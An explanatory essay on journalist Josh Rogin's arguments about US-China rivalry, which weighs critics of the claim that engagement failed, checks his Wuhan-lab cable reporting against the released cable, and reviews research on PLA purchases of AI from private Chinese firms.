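# Josh Rogin on US-China technology rivalry, and his critics

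## Who Josh Rogin is and what he argues about China

Josh Rogin is an American journalist who writes about foreign policy and national security, especially China. He joined the Washington Post as a columnist in 2016. His book *Chaos Under Heaven* (2021) describes how the first Trump administration remade US policy toward China. He is usually considered a China hawk, someone who sees China's government as a serious threat and favours confronting or restricting it.

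Rogin came to write about China by accident. In *Is China Turning Crisis Into Opportunity?*, an Ark Media podcast interview with Dan Senor from spring 2021, he said he had wanted to be a scholar of US-Japan relations. He studied at George Washington University, lived in Tokyo, and then worked as a paralegal at a law firm in Philadelphia, where in about 2003 he found research on China's support for the government of Sudan. He and Joshua Eisenman, a friend at a think tank, turned it into an opinion piece for the Straits Times of Singapore, arguing that Washington must not ignore China's complicity in atrocities in Sudan. The law firm nearly fired him for publishing it, but the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun hired him after reading it and sent him to cover the Pentagon.

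Rogin began reporting on China at Federal Computer Week, a trade magazine about government technology, and continued at Congressional Quarterly. He then spent four years at Foreign Policy magazine before moving to the Daily Beast and, in 2014, according to Talking Biz News, to Bloomberg's opinion site. Roush (2016) reported that May, in *Bloomberg columnist Rogin joins Washington Post*, that the Post had hired him to write a "heavily-reported opinion blog" on diplomacy. The description fits his columns, which take a strong point of view and also break news. When much of the newsroom was covering Trump and Russia, Rogin asked his editor if he could cover China instead. By his count, the paper paid for two dozen trips to Asia over three years.

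Josh Rogin appears to be Lead Global Security Analyst at Washington Post Intelligence, an analysis service run by the newspaper. The McCain Institute's *Josh Rogin*, an undated biography, gives him that title, and the Global Taiwan Institute's *Josh Rogin*, also undated, gives nearly the same one. Many profiles still list him as a Post columnist, which seems out of date.

### Engagement and the turn against it

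Rogin criticizes engagement, the US policy from the 1970s to the mid-2010s of pursuing trade, talks and people-to-people exchanges with China. Its supporters hoped it would improve relations, and some also hoped it would lead to political reform in China. Engagement began with President Nixon's visit in 1972 and peaked around the turn of the century, when Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations (ordinary tariff terms without a yearly vote) and China joined the World Trade Organization.

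Supporters of engagement did not all hope for the same thing. Bob Davis, who interviewed several of the policy's makers, said in China Books Review's *Broken Engagement* (2025) that President Clinton's economic team, including Robert Rubin, Larry Summers and Charlene Barshefsky, always thought pressing China on human rights was very unlikely to work. They saw China's entry to the World Trade Organization as an enormous opportunity, and put some safeguards into the deal. Davis said Rubin thought a better economy might also help human rights, but that this was a low priority for him. Critics of engagement describe a much larger ambition. A former official in the Trump White House told The Wire China that the policy had fundamentally aimed at "the remaking of China". The difference matters because judging whether engagement failed depends on whether it was meant to open a market or to change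 a political system.

Doubts grew after Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in late 2012. The formal break came on 18 December 2017, when President Trump announced a new National Security Strategy. ChinaFile's *Trump’s National Security Strategy and China* (2017) records that Trump called China a "strategic competitor" and, together with Russia, a "revisionist power" (a state that wants to overturn the existing order). Matt Pottinger, who ran Asia policy on the National Security Council at the time, later told the Hoover Institution that from 2017 onward the White House recognised that its long-held assumptions about China had failed.

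That judgment spread well beyond Trump's circle. When the Council on Foreign Relations, part of the foreign policy establishment, interviewed the scholar Aaron Friedberg for *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, the host took it as given that the United States got China wrong and introduced the topic as why. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, calls what replaced engagement a "Counter China Coalition", the subject of The Wire China's *David Shambaugh on the U.S. and China's Love-Hate Cycle* (2025). It is less clear how firmly the turn has held. In the Hoover Institution's *Inside Trump's China Policy* (2026), the former State Department adviser Miles Yu and the China scholar Elizabeth Economy debated whether Trump's second administration was continuing the first one's approach or departing from it.

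### *Chaos Under Heaven* and its four factions

Rogin's book covers the years of this turn, from the 2016 election to the pandemic. Its title comes from a saying attributed to Mao Zedong, that there is great chaos under heaven and the situation is excellent. Rogin takes it to mean that disorder in Washington suits the Party. The book opens a week before the election, with Chinese leaders meeting two senior Obama officials, John Kerry and Susan Rice. Everyone in the room expected Hillary Clinton to win.

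Most of the book is about people in the Trump administration fighting one another over China. Rogin sorts them into four factions.

- The superhawks wanted the sharpest confrontation. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, and the trade adviser Peter Navarro were the loudest of them.
- The hardliners also wanted to confront Beijing, but by working through the machinery of government. Pottinger did much of the planning, with Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as allies higher up.
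- The Wall Street clique wanted a trade deal and calm markets. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and the economic adviser Gary Cohn belonged to it, and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner often took its side.
- The "Axis of Adults" is Rogin's name for senior figures such as Defense Secretary James Mattis and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, who tried to hold foreign policy steady around an erratic president.

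None of the four controlled Trump, which is central to Rogin's story. During the transition, Trump took a phone call from Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, without knowing that it broke decades of diplomatic practice. The press ridiculed him, and in Rogin's telling the embarrassment soured him on Taiwan for years. Once in office, he sidelined the hawks from his campaign while Mnuchin, Cohn and Kushner looked for a deal. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of *Chaos Under Heaven*, Pompeo and Pence had overruled the pro-business side by 2018, and tariffs and a trade war followed.

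Rogin gives Beijing some credit for that outcome. Tiana Lowe describes his reasoning in her Washington Examiner review, *China’s predictable chaos*. In 2018 Trump would have settled for a basic agreement, with some action on stolen intellectual property and guaranteed purchases of American goods. If Chinese leaders had agreed to that, the hawks would have lost their chance to turn the whole government away from engagement. But Chinese leaders assumed that a businessman would back down first, so they fought, and the tariffs stayed.

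In other chapters, Rogin turns from the White House to look for Chinese influence in universities, technology companies and stock markets. In one, "Cold War Redux", he asks whether a new cold war has begun. The last chapter covers the outbreak of Covid-19, on which Rogin had already made news by publishing diplomatic cables about a laboratory in Wuhan.

### The argument in five steps

Rogin makes his case in pieces, across the book, his columns and his interviews. Put in order, it goes like this.

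1. Engagement rested on a bet about where China was heading, and the bet failed. In Lowe's summary of the book, the experiment was to democratise China through trade and cooperation. Rogin told Senor that the evidence against it was clear by 2015. About 49 percent of the Obama administration could see this by then, he joked, but the other part included the president, Kerry and Rice, so the policy hardly changed.

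2. The Party used the openness to gain strength. Rogin said in the same interview that China had abused its trade status and its membership of the World Trade Organization. One channel was technology. The New York Journal of Books, reviewing *Chaos Under Heaven*, picked out the cases of Boeing and General Electric, which felt pressure from Beijing to hand over know-how bit by bit as the price of access to the Chinese market. The review also cited the US government's trade investigation, which in March 2018 put the cost of stolen intellectual property, forced technology transfer and unfair subsidies at $50 billion a year or more. The other channel was influence. Rogin says the Party puts money into American campuses, companies, Wall Street firms and Hollywood studios, often through proxies. He allows that any given event or grant may be harmless, and sees the danger in the dependence that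 the money creates.

3. Chinese firms answer to the state. China hawks often put this in its strongest form: no Chinese company can refuse an order from the government. Rogin's own wording is more careful. He told Senor that the companies in question are "more and more controlled" by the Party, which is a claim about a trend. In a column that Newsday carried in June 2019 he wrote that "for Beijing, economics and national security are closely linked". His example in the interview was vaccines. Beijing, he said, offered them to Brazil on condition that Brazil drop its opposition to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, so that a public health programme also won business for a company.

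4. American money and technology therefore help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. This is the step he has documented most fully, and the money part works through index funds. A company such as MSCI publishes a list of shares, the index, and funds that track the index have to buy whatever is on it. Rogin wrote in 2019 that nearly $14 trillion in US investment funds followed MSCI's indexes or used them as a yardstick. MSCI was about to quadruple the weight of mainland Chinese shares, which would send about $80 billion into China. People with a pension would own those shares without having chosen them. His leading case appears in *Americans shouldn’t be forced to invest in China’s military* (2020), a Washington Post column about the China Communications Construction Company. This state-owned firm built artificial islands in the South China Sea. Its subsidiaries build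 PLA Navy ships and military telecoms networks, and it has a Military-Civil Fusion Office, named after the state policy of making civilian technology and firms available to the armed forces. The US government had just put sanctions on the firm, and American index money could still reach it.

5. The United States should restrict both the money and the technology. On money Rogin is blunt: Wall Street must stop steering American savings to state-owned firms that commit "bad acts". On technology he asks for something narrower, a "limited decoupling" of critical goods. He told Senor that this meant making more masks, drug ingredients and semiconductors at home, and competing with China abroad over telecoms networks and artificial intelligence. For the same reason he opposed waiving the patents on American mRNA vaccines, which he thought would hand the country's biotechnology to the Party.

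The fourth step also has a political effect. Once millions of Americans own shares in a Chinese company, sanctions on it hurt American savers, which gives Washington a reason to hold back. Rogin believes Beijing understood this and pressed the index providers for that reason. His example in 2019 was Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that faced possible sanctions over its role in the detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. MSCI's spokesperson told him that MSCI had consulted institutional investors widely before adding Chinese shares, and that an index should not change to suit the opinions of particular investors.

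He also addressed the objections that the fifth step, cutting Chinese firms off from American capital, might raise tensions, send business to rival markets and cost investors money. He answered in the 2020 column that Washington would have to punish these firms anyway for as long as Beijing used them to expand its military and do harm, so investors would lose money either way.

### Where he differs from other hawks

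Rogin shares the hawks' diagnosis but criticizes several of the people who acted on it. In the book, he mocks Bannon for leading a populist movement against China after making money there. His harshest criticism is of Trump. He reports that Trump told a US senator that America could do nothing if China took Taiwan, and that Trump relied on personal rapport with Xi to win trade concessions. Rogin also says that Xi assured Trump by phone in early 2020 that warm weather would end the coronavirus, and that Trump repeated the claim to the public. Rogin thinks Trump was right to upend the old policy but could not replace it.

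He criticizes Democrats just as harshly. He faults Obama's team for courting Xi's government long after the warning signs appeared, and the Biden administration for holding meetings about process in its first months while China shipped vaccines to dozens of countries. He wanted the United States to give poorer countries better vaccines, with no conditions attached. "We can't fight something with nothing," he told Senor. He also disliked how Trump treated the World Health Organization, which he considers badly flawed but worth repairing from the inside.

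People who agree with Rogin sometimes go further than he does on the question of a new cold war. Demetri Kofinas, who interviewed him for Hidden Forces' *The Sources of Chinese Communist Party Conduct*, wrote in his introduction that the threat arguably calls for the urgency America brought to the Soviet Union in 1946. Rogin told Senor that he wanted neither a cold war nor a hot one, and complained that China's defenders use both phrases to discourage any response. His book treats the first Cold War partly as a warning. The diplomat George Kennan proposed to contain the Soviet Union mainly by political and economic means, but by 1950 Washington was relying heavily on military force to carry out his idea.

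Rogin also distinguishes the Party from the Chinese people. He argued that hiding information about the virus was "not in China's interest" but served Xi and the Party, which cannot admit a mistake. Chinese citizens suffered for it, as did the doctors the authorities punished and the journalists they jailed. He does not always keep to this distinction when he speaks. In the same interview, he says "the Chinese" are way ahead on vaccine exports and are planning for reconstruction contracts, when he plainly means the government.

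## What his reporting from officials and leaked documents shows

Rogin's case rests mostly on interviews with insiders and on internal papers he obtained. He had exceptional access to Trump's officials for *Chaos Under Heaven*, and he names many of his sources. *Trump's China Policy*, a review in The American Spectator, contrasted this with Bob Woodward's books about presidents, which rely on anonymous sources. It also called the book journalism's "first take" on Trump's China policy rather than history.

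### Two examples from the book

In December 2016, members of Trump's incoming team met Yang Jiechi, one of China's most senior foreign policy officials. Rogin reports that Yang lectured them for at least two hours on Beijing's grievances and demands. Steve Bannon replied that "everything is on the table" and that Trump would make no commitments before a full review of China policy. In *China’s aggression and the Trump administration’s shortsightedness*, an otherwise fairly critical review, Jude Blanchette singled out this scene as one that future historians will probably use. Blanchette held the chair in China studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

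He also credits Rogin with explaining where the "U.S. Strategic Framework for the Indo-Pacific" came from. The paper, since declassified, was meant to guide Trump's policy in Asia. According to Rogin, Matt Pottinger led the work. Pottinger wanted the United States to do more with what he saw as the "front-line states", the countries closest to China and most affected by its rise.

Reporting like this can establish who was in a room, who wrote a paper and what they hoped it would do. Anyone can read the framework, and others at the Yang meeting can confirm or dispute the account, which matters because the story reflects well on Bannon. But a strategy paper records what its drafters wanted, which may have little to do with what the president did. Rogin himself writes that Trump changed direction so often, sometimes within a day, that nobody really knew what his China policy was. Ellen Bork,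 who reviewed the book in Persuasion's *Seeing China Clearly*, retells one of his best examples. When Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a member of the family behind Huawei, American officials kept the news from Trump while he dined with Xi because they worried about what he might do.

Rogin's reporting cannot settle whether engagement failed, because that depends on decades of Chinese behaviour and on how China would have behaved under a different US policy. Even complete records of the Trump White House's meetings would not show this. An official who tells Rogin that engagement failed is giving an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, and quoting it accurately does not make it correct.

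### Sources who had already changed their minds

Rogin calls his 2003 discovery of the Sudan documents his "awakening" on China. He writes that almost everyone he interviewed had a similar moment, when they realised that competition with China was the world's most important foreign policy issue. Many said they had also awakened to the "aggressive and malign character" of China's leadership.

This near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. The people with the best stories about confronting China are those who chose to work on it. A specialist who studied the same record and decided that engagement had worked tolerably well was less likely to join that effort, and so less likely to end up in the book. Many of the sources also know one another. Persuasion's review mentions the "Bingo Club", a loose network of experts, officials and activists whom Rogin credits with exposing Chinese influence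 operations. Members of a network may have reached their view together, so their agreement should not be treated as independent confirmation.

The selection probably distorts the book's assessment of China more than its account of the infighting. Rogin also describes the Wall Street clique, who had no such conversion, and The American Spectator's reviewer found that he "plays no favorites" among Trump's officials. He states his purpose openly in the prologue: "If you haven’t yet had your awakening, this book aims to ..."

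Blanchette mainly objects that Americans have been having this awakening since 1949. He lists earlier alarms, some careful and some paranoid, including W. Cleon Skousen's *The Naked Communist* (1958), Richard Bernstein and Ross Munro's *The Coming Conflict With China* (1997), and Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015). Peter Navarro, who became one of the people Rogin calls superhawks, co-wrote another, *Death by China* (2011). Rogin writes that the Trump administration "played the first round" of a "new game". Blanchette calls this a "rather ahistoric portrait". The two countries had already fought each other in Korea, Clinton had sent two carrier battle groups toward Taiwan in the crisis of 1995–96, and an American spy plane had collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

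Blanchette finds Rogin's account of the Obama years especially thin. Rogin accuses Obama's White House of "willful blindness" toward an increasingly assertive China. Blanchette accepts that one can argue Obama should have been tougher, but points out that people were openly worrying about a cold war with China during Obama's first term. Henry Kissinger warned in 2011 that elites in both countries were starting to emphasise conflict over cooperation. deLisle and Goldstein (2021), in *After Engagement*, also date the criticism of engagement as naive to Obama's presidency. Rogin's own reporting doesn't fit well with "blindness" either. He writes that Obama's officials thought they needed Beijing for things they cared about more, such as climate change and the Iran nuclear deal. That sounds like a conscious trade-off, though possibly a bad one.

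Bork begins her defence of the book with the Party's actions, saying that Xi broke promises to Obama about cybertheft and the South China Sea, and that his government carried out the abuses in Xinjiang and destroyed Hong Kong's autonomy. She ends her review with Rogin's conclusion that "the hard-liners came out on top because the CCP proved them right."

This is a good answer to the worry about sources, because the repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong is on the public record regardless of whom Rogin interviewed. It is also a fair answer to anyone who reads Blanchette's list as a history of false alarms, though Blanchette does not quite say that. But it supports the hardliners' view of the Party better than it supports their policy. Beijing cracked down on Hong Kong despite pressure from these same officials, who were in government at the time.

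### Did engagement fail?

The best-known version of the claim came from two Democrats, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both later ran China policy under Biden. ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?* summarises their 2018 essay as arguing that presidents of both parties had been too confident that they could "mold China to the United States’ liking".

The most detailed rebuttal is *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (2019), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. He splits the claim into three parts: that engagement failed to bring China into the American-led international order, that it failed to liberalise China's politics, and that the United States would be better off if it had never tried.

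Johnston argues that there are many international orders and that China treats them differently. It strongly supports the United Nations and the norm of sovereignty, but rejects rules about how governments should treat their own citizens politically. Its support for trade rules is somewhere in between. Using figures from the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, he finds that five of eleven measures of how easy China makes trade improved between 2015 and 2017, while two got worse. Barriers to trade in services rose in more sectors than they fell, though most of the increases were small and the average came down slightly. In a 1997 speech, Clinton named six areas where engagement should draw China in. Johnston thinks China had become more supportive of the rules in five of them, including arms control and the environment. The exception was human rights, where he sees no progress over the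 period and considerable regression under Xi.

Johnston says officials mostly did not predict that China would liberalise politically, and that critics have invented this prediction. Clinton's Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, told senators in 1997 that progress on rights would be "gradual, at best", and "by no means inevitable". Officials did expect trade to make Chinese society more open in its attitudes. Johnston thinks they were right about that, citing surveys in which young, educated city dwellers and people who work with foreigners hold more liberal views. MacroPolo (2019), a research group on China's economy, studied public sources from the Clinton years and also concluded that engagement had real successes and was no "abject failure".

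Officials hedged more than their critics admit, but some of Johnston's quotations support the critics. In early 1997 Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it’s inevitable." Johnston generously reads this as a forecast of pressure from society rather than of democracy. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, said that closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society".

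Johnston thinks the claim's supporters have hardly defended its last part. If Washington had refused to engage, it might have started competing with China twenty years earlier. Or it might have faced a poorer but fully mobilised China, shut out of world markets and institutions, that put more pressure on Taiwan and helped North Korea and Iran toward nuclear weapons. Johnston cannot prove that this worse outcome was more likely, and does not claim to, but he asks critics of engagement to explain why the outcome they imagine was.

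David Shambaugh takes a position close to Rogin's in *Breaking the Engagement* (2025). Paul Heer, in *An Engaging Look at U.S. – China Relations*, quotes Shambaugh's verdict that the engagement strategy "has failed miserably". Shambaugh thinks the strategy rested on naivety about China's aims and an idealistic belief that America could shape China into a liberal democracy, and that neither survived Xi's rise. Heer, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia and a friend of Shambaugh's, objects that the book doesn't address what Beijing wants. Shambaugh appears to think China means to replace the United States as the dominant power. Heer thinks it wants as much influence as it can get in a world with several powers, partly because it doubts that it could achieve dominance. If Heer is right, a policy built to stop a bid for domination could provoke China needlessly.

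Johnston and Shambaugh seem to contradict each other about what supporters of engagement believed, partly because they are describing different people. Johnston covers only officials in the executive branch, while Shambaugh covers a wider coalition of Americans with a stake in the relationship, many of whom may well have hoped for more than the officials did. If Shambaugh is right that Xi's rise destroyed engagement, the policy may still have been a reasonable bet before Xi took power in 2012, which is a further problem for Rogin.

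Other critics of engagement do not rely on the argument about democracy. Aaron Friedberg, author of *Getting China Wrong*, says Washington underestimated how resilient and ruthless the Party was. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review of the book in The National Interest, replies that engagement "just hasn’t succeeded yet", which is hard to disprove. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist scholar, thinks engagement was a historic blunder because it helped a rival grow rich, and a richer China was bound to challenge America's position in Asia. Johnston's evidence about officials' hopes does not bear on Mearsheimer's objection. But the objection does depend on the United States having been able to slow China's growth without too much harm to itself, which is another claim about what would have happened under a different policy.

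Rogin's claim that China became more repressive during engagement is well supported, since even Johnston agrees. Showing that the policy failed also requires an argument about its aims, and his interviews cannot provide the comparison needed to show that an earlier confrontation would have worked better.

### The Wuhan cables

Outsiders cannot easily check most of Rogin's scenes, but they can check his most famous scoop because the main document behind it became public. In *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab*, a column published on 14 April, Rogin (2020) reported that American diplomats had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology and sent Washington two cables about it in 2018. The institute had a new laboratory at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest grade of containment. Rogin had obtained the first cable, dated 19 January 2018, and quoted its warning of "a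 serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" needed to run the lab safely. He also quoted a passage describing research by Shi Zhengli's team on bat coronaviruses that can attach to the same human receptor as the SARS virus.

Rogin's description of the cables went further than the quotations. He called them "two official warnings" about inadequate safety at a lab doing "risky studies", and wrote that the first warned that the lab's bat coronavirus work "represented a risk of a new SARS-like pandemic". An unnamed official called it "a warning shot". Rogin did not claim that Covid-19 came from the lab. He wrote that conclusive proof was missing, that there was no evidence of an engineered virus, and that the institute's scientists denied any role. But he also quoted an unnamed senior official who said the case for a leak was "packed with bullet points" and the other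 side had almost nothing.

The column spread quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Senator Ted Cruz called it a "DAMN big deal" and that prominent liberal journalists also shared it. In a letter to Pompeo released by Sen. Murphy's office, two Democratic senators repeated the claim that the diplomats had warned of severe safety and management weaknesses. Other readers could not check that claim against the cable. According to Pekingnology's *Josh Rogin's WashPo column & book misrepresents a U.S. diplomatic cable*, Rogin declined to release the full text when scientists asked questions about it.

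The Washington Post sued for the cable, and the State Department released it in July 2020 with parts blacked out. A Post news report said the leaked contents had "sparked unproven speculation" among senior officials about a lab accident.

The U.S. State Department's cable *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018) contains both of Rogin's quotations. It lists the staff shortage under a heading about obstacles that "Impede Research", and its summary gives the shortage as a reason why the lab's "current productivity is limited". Rogin did not invent the safety problem, since the diplomats wrote that the lab needed the missing staff to operate safely. But the visible text describes a lab that was doing too little work because it lacked trained people, not one that was working dangerously.

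The passage on bat viruses comes under a heading about the institute's discoveries "Despite Limitations". The diplomats wrote that the viruses could probably pass from bats to people, and that continued surveillance was therefore critical for predicting outbreaks. They were describing a danger from the bats, rather than the danger from the lab that Rogin described in his column.

The column also conflated the BSL-4 lab with the coronavirus research. The diplomats listed three viruses that the institute had permission to study in the new lab, none of them a coronavirus. Rogin made a smaller error when he wrote that the lab reached the top safety level in 2015. The cable he had dates the end of construction to 2015 and accreditation to February 2017.

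Angela Rasmussen, a virologist then at Columbia University, had said in April that Rogin's quotation did not suggest safety problems in the bat virus work. When the cable came out, she wrote on Twitter that it contained no concerns about the institute's work, which the diplomats had presented as a success story. She was right about the research, judging by the visible text. An employee of Xinhua, China's state news agency, made the criticism most fully in his personal newsletter, Pekingnology. He counted about 100 quoted words in the 1,350-word column and noted the subject line of the second cable, from April 2018: "China Virus Institute Welcomes More U.S. Cooperation on Global Health Security."

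Rogin replied in July by tweeting what he said were the blacked-out passages. He wrote that they described Chinese mishandling of oversight and warned of "an infectious disease event coming from the lab". The newsletter's writer was doubtful, asking why Trump's State Department would hide something that embarrassed China and why Rogin had not quoted it in April. Part of the answer to the first question is that the codes on the released copy stand for internal deliberations and personal privacy, which officials often withhold whatever the subject.

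The campaign group U.S. Right to Know later reported, in *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning*, that it had obtained the whole cable through a lawsuit and that the cable confirmed the passages Rogin had tweeted were real. Chinese health officials had refused Shi permission to study the SARS virus in the BSL-4 lab and had given no reason. The diplomats found it "interesting" that her colleagues could still study SARS-like viruses from bats. They thought China would probably need more technical help from abroad to run the lab safely.

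That vindicates Rogin on oversight. It gives less support to his claim about a pandemic, because none of the restored sentences that U.S. Right to Know quotes contains a warning of an outbreak from the lab. The group also cites other documents showing that the institute's own rules let staff handle bat coronaviruses at BSL-2, a much lower safety level, unless the experiments used animals. Any serious danger may have been in those ordinary labs rather than in the new one that the diplomats were writing about.

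Rogin had weaker evidence for his account of the second cable. He wrote about what "the cables" warned, but said he had obtained only the first. An internal email that the U.S. State Department (2024) released summarises what appears to be the second cable, and the summary is mostly about who designed the lab and who was training its staff. CNN (2020) reported that a French official said in the same cable that French experts had given the lab biosafety training and would continue to do so.

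His sources also had their own motives. Rogin reported that the cables were circulating again because officials were debating whether the virus came from the lab. The emptywheel blog post *NY Times Finds Trump Administration Inserted Wuhan Cables Into The Aluminum Tubes* compares the episode to the intelligence about aluminium tubes that was used to build support for the Iraq war, and cites a New York Times report that senior officials were pressing spy agencies for evidence against the lab. This does not identify Rogin's source. David Feith (2023), who appears in Rogin's book as one of the State Department's hardliners, later told Congress that the cables were prescient.

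Rogin was the first to find a real and newsworthy document, and he quoted it accurately. But with help from anonymous officials, he described it as more alarming than it was while readers could not see it. A leaker's motives are a good reason to publish a document in full, even though they do not make it false.

### Alarmism and hostility to Asian Americans

Some critics think hawkish writing about China is dangerous even when it is accurate. Responsible Statecraft's *China*, an article about Mearsheimer and Senator Josh Hawley that does not mention Rogin, warns that a confrontational stance, especially over Taiwan, risks a direct war with an opponent far stronger than any the United States has recently fought. Bork would answer the general charge of alarmism by saying that the alarm follows from what the Party has done.

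Another criticism is that such coverage feeds hostility to Asian Americans. The novelist Viet Thanh Nguyen and the political scientist Janelle Wong made this argument in the Washington Post in 2021, after a rise in anti-Asian violence. They called China "an extremely bad actor" on espionage and human rights, but argued that when officials and pundits attack China, Americans fall back on an old suspicion that Asian Americans are disloyal. They said nobody treats Russian Americans this way over Russian hacking. They also pointed to a government initiative that civil rights groups said could lead to racial profiling of Chinese American scientists.

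Tenzin Dorjee, a Tibetan exile and doctoral student at Columbia, answered them in the same newspaper. Hot Air's *Post op-ed*, a blog post that sides with Dorjee, quotes both articles. Dorjee wrote that many of Beijing's harshest critics are Asian American, including Uyghur refugees and Hong Kong democrats, and that asking lawmakers to stay quiet would sacrifice people in China for no proven gain. He said no research had found that legitimate criticism of Beijing causes violence against Asians. This is a fair reply about violence, though a lack of studies doesn't rule out an effect, and it doesn't address the complaint about profiling.

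The quoted passages do not name Rogin. CJR's article about his Wuhan column reported complaints from Asian Americans about rising bigotry, but those complaints concerned Trump's phrases "Chinese virus" and "Wuhan virus". Dorjee's defence works for writers who distinguish the Chinese government from the Chinese people, which Rogin usually but not always does.

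## What laws, contracts and court cases show about Chinese technology firms

The questions Rogin raises in his columns on investment can be checked company by company. In the 2019 column that Newsday carried, he asked whether the index provider MSCI even knew if the Chinese firms in its indexes had ties to the PLA or the Ministry of State Security, or took part in island building, weapons production or human rights abuses. He also wrote that Chinese law barred American regulators from checking these firms' audits. In his August 2020 column on the state-owned builder of the South China Sea islands, he wrote that Americans were also invested in "scores of other Chinese companies" that were helping Beijing expand.

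Technology firms are harder to judge than the island builder, since many are private and sell mostly to civilians. Arguments about them often merge three claims: that the state can compel a firm to help the military, that the firm does supply the PLA, and that every Chinese firm is a threat. Laws help show whether the state can compel a firm, and purchasing records help show whether the firm supplies the PLA. Even if the first two claims are true of some firms, it doesn't follow that every Chinese firm is a threat.

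### How civil-military fusion works

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace Chinese leaders' efforts to connect the defence industry with the civilian economy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. The three authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They say Beijing wants civilian technology to reach the PLA faster and newcomers to compete with the state-owned companies that have long dominated military supply. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but they think its goals remain the same.

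Much of this happens through ordinary purchasing. The PLA publishes a request, companies bid, and the PLA announces a winner. Firms have good commercial reasons to take part. Military work can pay better than work in the crowded civilian market, registered suppliers get subsidies, and winning one public contract can lead to others that are open by invitation only.

The state can also legally demand help. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian resources once it declares a mobilisation. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In state-owned firms, the Party committee has a say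 in major decisions. Its influence in private firms varies, and outsiders can rarely tell how strong it is.

Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department in Trump's first term, argued in 2019 that China's technology giants have no real ability to refuse if the Party asks for their data, foreign technology or access to the networks they run. He thinks this power is itself the problem. On this view, a clean record offers little reassurance, because the Party could later give orders to a firm that has no military business now.

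Ford's argument is persuasive for a company that runs a telecoms network, where one secret order could do lasting damage. It is less useful for distinguishing between companies, since the same laws also bind food companies. To show that a firm is dangerous, one must also show that it has something the state would want. One also cannot tell from the laws how often officials use them. The PLA would have less reason to advertise for bids if it could easily order any software firm to work for it, though Beijing may well be prepared to compel firms that money doesn't persuade.

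### Which firms sell to the PLA

One of the clearest links between American money and a PLA supplier involves 4Paradigm, an AI company in Beijing. The Washington Post reported the case in an article that the Bowling Green Daily News republished as *Biden administration concerned about U.S. investments in Chinese tech companies* (2021). In September 2020, a PLA purchasing database listed a contract between 4Paradigm and the Armored Forces Academy, which trains tank soldiers, for "battalion command decision-making and human-machine teaming software". A few months later, Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital China, an affiliate of the Silicon Valley venture firm, made legal investments that helped the company raise $700 million.

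A spokesperson for 4Paradigm said its products were only for civilian uses and it had no licence to supply the military. When the Post asked if she was denying that the contract existed, she had nothing to add. James Mulvenon, a PLA expert at a defence contractor, said he had known Chinese companies to sell to the PLA without the licence. He thought the software could become part of the PLA's battlefield network. However, the contract was with an academy and does not show that any fighting unit used the software.

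This is close to what Rogin had warned about, except that professional investors chose 4Paradigm, while the savers in his columns got their Chinese shares through an index. Some policy experts told the Post that the money itself hardly mattered, because China has plenty and other investors would step in. A senior Biden administration official answered that a prominent American fund also brings credibility, management expertise and contacts, which a loan from a Chinese state bank does not.

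Ryan Fedasiuk, the CSET analyst who described the contract to the Post, had already studied 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA. He found that 61 percent were private and that only 8 percent appeared on American export control and sanctions lists.

McFaul and colleagues later used a much larger dataset of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts, which the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices using keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul's team then looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

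State-owned companies and research institutions with old defence ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. But 243 of the 338 winners, or 72 percent, were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech recognition company iFlytek, won 20 of them, including one for a speech processing and translation system. Defense One (2025) highlighted the drone maker Tengden, whose TB-001 resembles the American Reaper and is one of the first known complete military systems that the PLA has bought from a company outside state ownership.

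The nontraditional vendors' military business was real but small. Where the notices gave a value, their contracts came to $100.8 million over two years, or a little over $400,000 per company, compared with $242.9 million in total for state-owned firms. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, less than a quarter of the state-owned firms' average. The researchers also could not tell whether civil-military fusion had brought these companies in or whether they would have bid anyway.

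Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, looked at the earlier stage, when the PLA asks for bids. They used a language model to translate more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, tools to make and spot deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once across more than 200 miles. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. In their view, the PLA described sensitive projects so openly because it wanted to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

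A request is evidence that the PLA wants something, but the PLA may never get it. Other researchers will struggle to check this study because the documents have gone offline and references to individual ones have been withheld.

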